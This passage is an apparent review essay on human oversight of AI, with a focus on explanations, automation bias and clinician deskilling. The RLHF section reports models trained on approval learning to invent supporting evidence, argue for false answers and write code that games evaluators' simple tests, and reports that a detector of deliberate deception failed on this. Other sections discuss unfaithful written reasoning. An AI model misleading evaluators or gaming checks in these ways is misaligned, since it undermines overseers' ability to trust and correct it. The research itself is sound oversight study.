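The share that evaluated all or most models for accuracy was 63% a year earlier, so practice seems to be improving. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a separate analysis of the 2023 survey, in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias.

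These figures probably make hospitals' checks look somewhat better than they are. Hospitals reported the figures themselves, about half responded in 2024, and 18% of those using predictive AI did not know whether anyone monitored it after introduction. Published descriptions of monitoring in routine operation are also rare, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* refers to only a small number of recent ones. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025), in an advisory on heart and stroke care in *Circulation*, describe considerable variation in how organisations test models locally and monitor them afterwards. The survey percentages also don't show how thorough the checks were. A hospital that looked at 50 cases could truthfully say that it had evaluated its model, but with so few cases it would miss a fall from 95% to 90% more often than it detected one.

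## Does seeing how a model reached its output help a person catch its errors?

A hospital can learn from monitoring that its model has been wrong more often this month, but the radiologist still has to judge the scan in front of her. In most experiments, people who were shown how a model reached its answer caught no more errors than before, and in some they caught fewer. People who try out the overseer's job still ask for this information. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave twelve people from psychology and computer science 82 test answers that an AI had graded, and 20 minutes to check the grades. Participants often tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know what the AI was capable of and how it reached its decisions.

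### What would make an error visible

"Transparency" can mean at least four things, and they would expose an error in different ways.

Documentation describes a model's general limits, for instance that it tends to miss bleeds just under the vault of the skull. An overseer can use it to recognise the kinds of case on which the model often fails, but not to establish that a particular output is wrong. The documentation therefore has to describe those cases by features she can see on the screen. A warning that accuracy drops "on data unlike the training data" is no use to someone who has never seen the training data.

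Some models are simple enough to follow from input to output, like a formula that prices an apartment from its size and number of bathrooms. Redoing the calculation rarely reveals an error, because the arithmetic is nearly always right. To catch an error, the overseer usually has to know enough about apartments to notice that the formula ignores something important about this one or gives something too much weight.

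Most current models are far too large to follow, so developers add an explanation of the single output. For an image, this is often a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced the answer, and for a text, a few highlighted words. An explanation can expose an error only if wrong outputs tend to come with different explanations from correct ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

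odds of error afterwards = odds of error before × P(explanation | wrong) / P(explanation | correct)

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of scans, and its overlay falls on a plausible spot for 90% of the correct outputs and 80% of the wrong ones. A plausible overlay lowers the chance of an error from 5% to about 4.5%, and an implausible one raises it to about 9.5%. If accepting a wrong output is as bad as overruling a correct one, overruling the model makes sense only if the chance of an error is at least 50%. To raise it that high, an implausible overlay would have to be 19 times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones, and here it is only twice as common.

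A language model can also write out its reasoning. If the overseer can check each step against the facts, she can find out whether the answer is correct, and it hardly matters whether the model actually reached it that way. But if she wants to know whether the model relied on something improper, such as a job applicant's surname, the written reasoning has to report what the answer was actually based on. Researchers call such reasoning faithful.

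### An apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a simple model. Some could see the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features of the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

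Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output followed that model's. On average, participants would have done better if they had adopted the model's price instead of adjusting it.

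The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula was bound to overprice it, since the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high gave the same result. The three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it had no true price. But the researchers also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula made larger errors on it than those who didn't, and people without any model made the smallest errors.

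Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments before they learned that there was a model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, some participants were also warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw the formula again corrected the model's error less than people who didn't see it. The difference was not significant among those who were warned. These results fit the researchers' explanation, but they don't show directly what people were paying attention to.

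The visible formula did help the researchers find the flaw. They noticed the large weight on bathrooms and chose the odd apartments to exploit it, which they point out would have been harder with a black box. A clear model may be more useful to a developer or auditor with time to look for weaknesses than to an overseer who has to judge the next case. However, all the participants were laypeople, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms with or without the formula.

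### Explanations and agreement

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With such an AI, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand its output.

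They therefore recruited 1,626 people for experiments with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus if they were right more than 90% of the time. They couldn't earn it just by following the AI, which was right on 84% of the reviews.

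On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People shown the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Accuracy was 88% when the AI's explanation, a set of highlighted words, was shown as well. On all three tasks, adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the answer and confidence, even when a researcher rather than software had picked the words.

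The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A small gain can offset a much larger loss if the AI is usually right. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, accepting one more of every 100 correct answers makes up for accepting five more of every 100 wrong ones. The explanations seem to have changed how readily people rejected an answer more than how well they spotted errors.

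Book reviews were an exception. Explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. The researchers also tried giving arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed less with these low-confidence answers, but their final accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves.

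Participants liked the explanations more than their results justified. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the best-liked explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. An employer who surveyed its overseers could easily conclude that the explanations were working. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. If someone can write a convincing argument for any answer, such an argument is weak evidence that the answer is right.

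Professionals might be harder to mislead. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician was to see two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had systematically biased. Half of the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each AI prediction. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

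| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have undone more than half of the harm or added to it. They clearly did not undo all of it, because accuracy with explanations was still well below accuracy without AI. Jabbour says in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account of the study from her university's Michigan Medicine, that much remains to be done before clinicians can learn from explanation tools why a model decides as it does. The study used written cases, so it can't show how clinicians would behave with a patient they could examine.

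*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with an overlay as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the overlay, but the second gain was not statistically significant. Because the overlay came last, that gain could also be due to a third look at the scans.

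### When checking is easier than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people ignore explanations when using them is as much work as doing the task. In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, which is one minus the hit rate.

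Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. If the suggested exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall somewhere. Following a highlighted route through a large maze is much easier than solving the maze. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the route and, in an exploratory analysis, also chose the right exit more often.

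Writing the same route out as directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than giving no explanation, because people had to trace every word on the maze. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate may well be above zero. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

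In a simplified form, this account says that a person will check an output if

e · q · v > effort

In this formula, e is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that checking reveals the error and lets her correct it, and v is what a correct answer is worth to her. If the AI errs 20% of the time and checking always works, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort for a 50-cent answer and a fifth of a cent for a one-cent answer. If the AI errs only 1% of the time, checking even the 50-cent answer is worth at most half a cent of effort. As models improve, checking therefore has to take less effort, or people will stop doing it. Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, likewise argue that explanations help when they let a person verify the answer.

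This explains much of the earlier evidence. Someone who wants to know whether a beer review is positive overall has to read the whole review, with or without highlighted words. The apartment formula let people verify how the model had calculated the price, but not whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom apartment. The warning about the unusual layout helped because it quickly showed people where to look, even though it contained no information about the model. An overlay on a chest X-ray marks the region that influenced the model, but the clinician still has to decide whether that region shows pneumonia.

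On two of their three tasks, however, Bansal and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong outputs when they saw explanations. The account doesn't explain this increase, because if an explanation only fails to make checking easier, people should accept as many wrong outputs as before. A likely reason is that an explanation can also make it easier to skip checking. In one review, the AI had highlighted a positive opening sentence, and a reader could stop there and miss the negative ending.

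The maze is also an unusually favourable case. A route that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, and the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault. Real explanation methods do not guarantee this, and no overlay can prove that a head scan shows a bleed. The closest everyday equivalent may be a language model that answers a question about a contract and quotes the clause it relied on. The overseer can look up the clause in seconds and see whether it supports the answer, but she will still miss an error if an unquoted clause overrides the quoted one.

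### Thinking before looking

Designers can also try to make people think before they accept an output, by asking for the overseer's own judgement before showing her the model's or by making her wait for the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such "cognitive forcing functions" in 2021. As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise the results, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer correct ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. That is a problem for employers who have to persuade staff to use these designs, because an overseer who resents answering first can type anything to get to the model's answer.

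Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 scans before seeing a model's answer. She is right on 90% of them and the model on 95%, and their errors are unrelated. The model makes 50 errors, and she disagrees with it on 45 of those. She also disagrees with it on 95 scans where she is wrong. Her first judgement therefore flags 90% of the model's errors, but the model is right in about two thirds of the 140 disagreements. Someone, perhaps a second reader, still has to settle those cases.

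A more radical design, called hypothesis-driven support, gives no recommendation. The system helps the person examine the evidence for and against different answers and leaves the conclusion to her. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared this design with recommendation-driven support. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a given theme connected some of the 16 words in a puzzle. The AI's help came from prepared GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time.

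The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they did differ in their criterion, the amount of evidence people wanted before saying that a theme was present. Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw a recommendation set their criterion 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty set it 0.34 lower. People with hypothesis-driven support set it 0.09 lower, a difference that could be chance. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling real themes from false ones but did not affect their criterion.

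Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a bias that accuracy figures don't reveal. The result is clearest for the recommendation with an explanation. The criterion for a bare recommendation differs from that for hypothesis-driven support by only 0.10, which is small given a standard error of 0.06 on each estimate. The criterion also measures how readily people say that a puzzle has a theme, not how readily they reject the AI's output. A lower criterion would make people more likely to miss the AI's error when it wrongly said there was a theme, but more likely to catch the error when it wrongly said there wasn't.

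Decisions took an average of 48.5 seconds with hypothesis-driven support and 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. For someone who decides 200 cases a day, that adds about 65 minutes. Hypothesis-driven support also gives the person no recommendation to reject, so they do the task with better tools instead of overseeing a system that does it. That may be better for rare and serious decisions, but it gives up most of the time the AI was meant to save.

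### Written reasoning and what it leaves out

A language model's written reasoning need not match the computation behind its answer, because the model generates that reasoning in the same way as any other text. It still looks like the most informative kind of transparency, because it covers the answer step by step in plain language. Turpin and colleagues reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that such explanations can be unfaithful. One can test for this by adding something to the question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

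An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) provides some newer evidence, although its main purpose was different. It studied procedural traces, which are accounts of the steps an AI claims to have taken, such as "I checked the candidates against the reviews". The overseers were five language models, not people. Each judged recommendations for restaurants that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the evidence always included a customer review that revealed this.

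The researchers varied only the trace and how the evidence was labelled. Each recommendation came with no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed account of each requirement, or a detailed account that also claimed to have re-examined the critical requirement. This claim was false for the wrong recommendations. The traces came from templates, so none of the steps they described had taken place.

In 4,551 judgements, confident traces did not lead the reviewing models to approve bad work; the models rejected over 99% of wrong recommendations whichever trace they saw, and also when they saw none. But when the reviews carried no label to show which restaurant they described, the models rejected more of the correct recommendations, 60% with the most detailed trace compared with 39% without a trace. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the models would catch nearly every error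 but also reject 570 correct recommendations with the most detailed trace, compared with about 370 without one.

The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next-80B's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed little. Qwen's confidence did not help identify its mistakes, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Labelling each review with its restaurant substantially reduced false rejections, but Qwen still rejected 25% of correct recommendations when it saw no trace and 65% when it saw the most detailed one.

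The evidence was the same with and without the trace, so the trace changed the decision on about 40 of every 100 correct recommendations. The models also had to give a reason for each decision. When the reviews had labels, nearly all the reasons the five models gave for false rejections were either a negative review or the lack of a review confirming some requirement. Someone who read such a reason would not learn that the model would often have accepted the same restaurant without the trace. This is limited evidence that the reasons were unfaithful, because Chen and colleagues did not count how often they mentioned the trace. A detailed trace may also have led the models to look for more confirmation, in which case the reasons were true but incomplete.

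The result for wrong recommendations may not hold where errors are harder to see, since the review that exposed the error was always shown. It also doesn't show how people would react to the same traces, because only language models judged these recommendations. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations mostly had the opposite effect on people, leading them to accept too much. The language models were also told to act as independent reviewers and verify claims, and they read every review each time, which a person with hundreds of recommendations to check would be unlikely to do.

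## What expertise does an overseer need, and does using the model erode it?

An explanation that makes an output easy to check is only useful to someone who can recognise errors in that output. In the earlier example of a language model that quotes a contract clause, a lawyer might remember the clause that overrides it, while a new assistant probably wouldn't. An overseer therefore needs to know the task. It also helps her to know where the model tends to fail, and she has to be able to correct the errors she finds. People often have one of these abilities without the others.

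### Knowing the task and knowing the model

Knowledge of the task improves an overseer's ability to tell the model's errors from its correct outputs (her sensitivity, in signal detection terms), because someone who has read thousands of head scans gets more evidence from each one. Knowledge of the model's failures mainly helps her set how much evidence to require before she judges an output wrong (her criterion), because she can better judge how likely an error is in the case in front of her.

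Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of scans: 20% of those taken soon after surgery, which make up a fifth of the total, and 1.25% of the rest. An overseer with a d′ of 1.9 who knows only the overall error rate, and uses the best single criterion, reduces the errors in 10,000 scans from 500 to about 420. If she knows the rate for each kind of scan and uses a separate criterion for each, about 335 errors remain. She removes about twice as many errors without reading scans any better. To do as well knowing only the overall rate, she would need a d′ of about 2.4.

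Knowing how to intervene is a separate skill from both. Participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to offer. A radiologist who finds a missed bleed also has to know how to amend the report and whom to phone before the patient reaches the operating theatre.

Employers can assign oversight to domain experts, who could do the task themselves, or to people trained to detect AI failures, whom Faas and colleagues call oversight experts. A domain expert can judge an output, supply the right answer, and notice a kind of failure that nobody has listed yet. But she may find the work dull. One approach that participants in the grading workshops liked was to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which are not necessarily the ones the AI got wrong.

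An oversight expert sees the same model across thousands of cases and can search systematically for its weaknesses, as did the researchers who noticed how heavily the apartment formula weighted bathrooms. But she can't recognise a bleed on a scan if she has never learned to. A hospital could have the oversight expert choose which scans need a second look and a radiologist examine them. The choice between the two experts depends partly on how much knowledge of the task protects people from wrong advice.

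### Experts who received wrong advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine diagnostic advice on eight chest X-rays. The second group often looks at chest X-rays but has less training in reading them. Each participant received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

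Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. But radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, which also suggests that people's opinions of a system don't reliably predict how they use it.

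In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for describing breast findings and deciding what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The researchers compared how accurate the same radiologists were when the suggestion was correct and when it was wrong. The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, but there were only five of them, compared with eleven in each of the other two groups, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

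The table gives the results of both experiments. The chest X-ray percentages are estimates from the published gaps and from the shares of physicians who got both or neither of their wrongly advised cases right. The last column gives the break-even error rate from the earlier condition for benefit. If the advice is wrong more often than that, these readers would improve on it.

| Readers | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Break-even error rate of the advice |
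|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: radiologists | 90% | 50% | 16% |
| Chest X-rays: other physicians | 75% | 38% | 40% |
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

Wrong advice seems to have hurt radiologists and other physicians about equally when they read chest X-rays, but only the radiologists were more accurate overall than the advice. The advice was right in 75% of cases, the radiologists in about 80%, and the other physicians in about 66%, so the other physicians' patients would have been better off with the advice alone. In the mammography experiment, where 70% of the suggestions in the main set were right, the very experienced readers scored about 71% and the inexperienced ones about 62%. Expertise did not prevent automation bias in either experiment, but it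 determined whether checking the advice improved accuracy.

The break-even points would change in practice, since people adapt to how often a system errs. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the mammography experiment had a far higher share of wrong suggestions than systems in clinical use do, and that its readings had no consequences for patients. Neither experiment included readings without advice, so the results can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway.

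In the 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, once with an AI's marks and once without. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 with the AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. These results suggest that experience protects readers well against false marks, although 30 readings per group are few.

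Experience may protect less well when the AI fails to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. An expert can inspect and dismiss a false mark, but she may not know where to look when a mark is missing. That would explain the difference between the studies, but they involved different readers, diseases and systems, and this one also included more AI errors than a clinic would see.

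### Can an employer tell who will be misled?

Group averages are of limited help to an employer who has to choose one person. In the chest X-ray experiment, 28% of radiologists got the right diagnosis in both of the cases where they were given wrong advice, and 28% in neither. Both figures are close to the 25% expected if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, so they are weak evidence that some radiologists are critical and others gullible. None of the traits that Gaube, Suresh and colleagues measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled. But with only two wrong-advice cases per person, the experiment could hardly have identified critical or gullible radiologists even if they exist.

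An employer who wants to know how well candidates catch a model's errors would therefore have to test each one on many planted errors. Twenty wrong outputs would distinguish someone who catches 80% from someone who catches 40%, but not reliably from someone who catches 60%. Asking about years in the profession is easier, but within a single specialty, experience may be a very poor predictor of this ability.

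### Doctors and faulty language-model advice

A language model gives advice in fluent text, often with reasons. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial of how doctors deal with errors in such advice, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were doctors from Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course covering what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

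Blinded reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning, which averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with recommendations that included errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covers all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for doctors, so the effect on those who read a faulty recommendation may have been larger still. With 22 doctors in each group, the trial was too small to show much about differences by level of experience.

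In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department at Columbia, DBMI, reports that the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did, and the physicians' accuracy held steady.

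The Columbia and mammography studies made different comparisons, so the Columbia result may not be as much better as it sounds. In the mammography study, Dratsch and colleagues found that even very experienced readers were 37 points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with correct ones, a gap that includes whatever readers gained from the correct suggestions. The Columbia figures describe how much advice raised or lowered accuracy, which is closer to the harm it did.

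Even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. So asking overseers for their judgement first seems worthwhile even when they are experts, despite the extra time. It would also keep them doing the task themselves, which may matter more the longer they work with the model.

### The practice that automation takes away

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the others, along with the tiring work of watching the system. The operator no longer practises her skills in ordinary work but still needs them when the automation fails, which happens rarely and often in a difficult situation. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before,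 although buyers often choose such systems mainly to reduce their need for skilled labour.

Her examples came from industrial processes, but the argument applies to any overseer who stops doing the task. It also implies that the problem may appear late. The radiologists who now check AI results learned to read scans without AI. A hospital could get good results from them for years, then find that their successors, who trained without as much practice reading scans alone, are worse at catching the same errors.

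Even a modest loss of skill can remove most of the benefit of oversight. With the model that is wrong on 5% of outputs, the overseer with a d′ of 1.9 who uses the best criterion prevents a net 78 of the 500 errors in 10,000 outputs. If lack of practice lowers her d′ to 1.5, she prevents a net total of about 25. Her net benefit falls by two thirds when her sensitivity falls by a fifth, because with weaker evidence she rightly intervenes less often.

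Direct evidence that using AI reduces doctors' skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The usual performance measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. Software that marks suspicious spots on the screen raises this rate while it is running. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%.

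According to Sánchez's summary, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI into routine practice. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

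A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or something else at the centres may have changed between the two periods. Patient selection is a particular worry because AI was available during the later period. If doctors tended to use it for patients at higher risk, the detection rate among the remaining patients would fall even if every doctor was as skilled as before. Comparing the same months at centres that had not introduced AI would have helped to rule out seasonal changes, and randomly assigning patients to AI or no AI would have addressed the selection problem.

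The fall could also be real but reflect a change of habit rather than a loss of skill. A doctor used to marks on the screen may look less carefully when they are missing, and she might recover within days of working without them. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over years, so a change of habit seems at least as plausible as forgetting. The study can't distinguish between the two, but the remedy would differ, since a reminder might be enough to correct a habit while lost skill needs practice.

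Even if the effect is real, clinics should not necessarily stop using the software. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points when it is on, about the smaller gain in the two trials, and using it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. A clinic that uses it for more than 40% of patients would still find adenomas in more people overall. This calculation assumes that the gain stays the same, but the doctors in such trials had learned to find adenomas largely without the software. If they become worse at spotting what it misses, the gain with AI may shrink too, and neither of these trials measured that.

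Later research has not yet settled whether doctors lose skills permanently or whether the loss occurs in other specialties. Sánchez searched four medical databases, most recently in August 2026, for studies of how well doctors perform unaided after using AI, and found only the one discussed above with direct evidence. Sánchez selected studies alone and did not aim for completeness, so others may exist.

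### Work that the overseer cannot check unaided

Even an overseer who keeps all her skills can become unable to judge a model's work if the work gets too hard for her. Training a model on people's ratings can damage its calibration, and it can also make the model's errors harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of this training, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the language model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook an error, the training rewards that error too.

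Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in ordinary training, without any instruction to deceive. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

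After the model was trained, the share of its outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the training signal. But the outputs were hardly more often correct, and the evaluators' judgements became worse.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
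| Questions about a text | Predicted ratings of answers to such questions | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the first row, the evaluators' hit rate fell from 59% to 35% after the models were trained, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a false answer. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to write. No people rated outputs during that training. Instead, the models were rewarded for passing two easy tests, which was designed to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The programming result therefore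 shows what happens when a model learns to satisfy a typical checker.

The models were small and are now old, and the time limits were strict. People could have caught the errors with more time, since others working without time limits had established the correct answers to the reading questions. But an overseer with a long queue is also short of time. The result also undermines the common assumption that an overseer who can catch the errors of one version of a model will be able to catch those of the next. If the developer trains the next version on the approval of people like her, its remaining errors will tend to be those that such people miss.

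Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. The method they used had been almost perfect at recognising when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was writing it, but it did no better than chance on answers that had become misleading as a side effect of ordinary training. An automatic detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore fail on the kind an overseer is more likely to meet.

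The newer skin diagnosis study shows that persuasive text still misleads people who lack the knowledge to evaluate it, though it does not test training on approval. Even a medical degree doesn't always help enough. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 74% with conventional resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little from a model that outscored them. Sánchez suggests it is because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, which recalls the maze experiments.

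For such work, an overseer needs help with the checking itself. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 doctors who had AI training and six cases. Three of the recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers had derived from the average of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

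This result is more encouraging than the income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where confidence scores changed what people relied on but didn't improve their decisions. The doctors may have had enough knowledge to find the right diagnosis once a red light made them look again. If so, the same signal would be less useful to an overseer who couldn't have solved the case herself. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The researchers planted the errors in one model's recommendations, so other models could detect them more easily than a mistake that all the models make.

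### What training has been shown to achieve

The calculation at the start of this section suggests that training overseers in a system's failures could help a great deal, but the trials of AI-trained doctors do not test this. Everyone in the 2025 trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the result shows that the course did not make them immune, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The course also covered language models in general. A doctor who knows that these models can invent facts still doesn't know which of six recommendations contains an invented fact.

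The traffic light gave doctors that kind of information for each case but taught them nothing they could use once it was gone. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues proposed something closer to real training in failure patterns, in which staff work through a library of test cases chosen to show where a system is strong and where it is weak. They left open what this would look like in practice. In their own results, the gap between correct and wrong advice was large for X-rays with signs of disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss things. A library could start with many such cases in which the AI is wrong.

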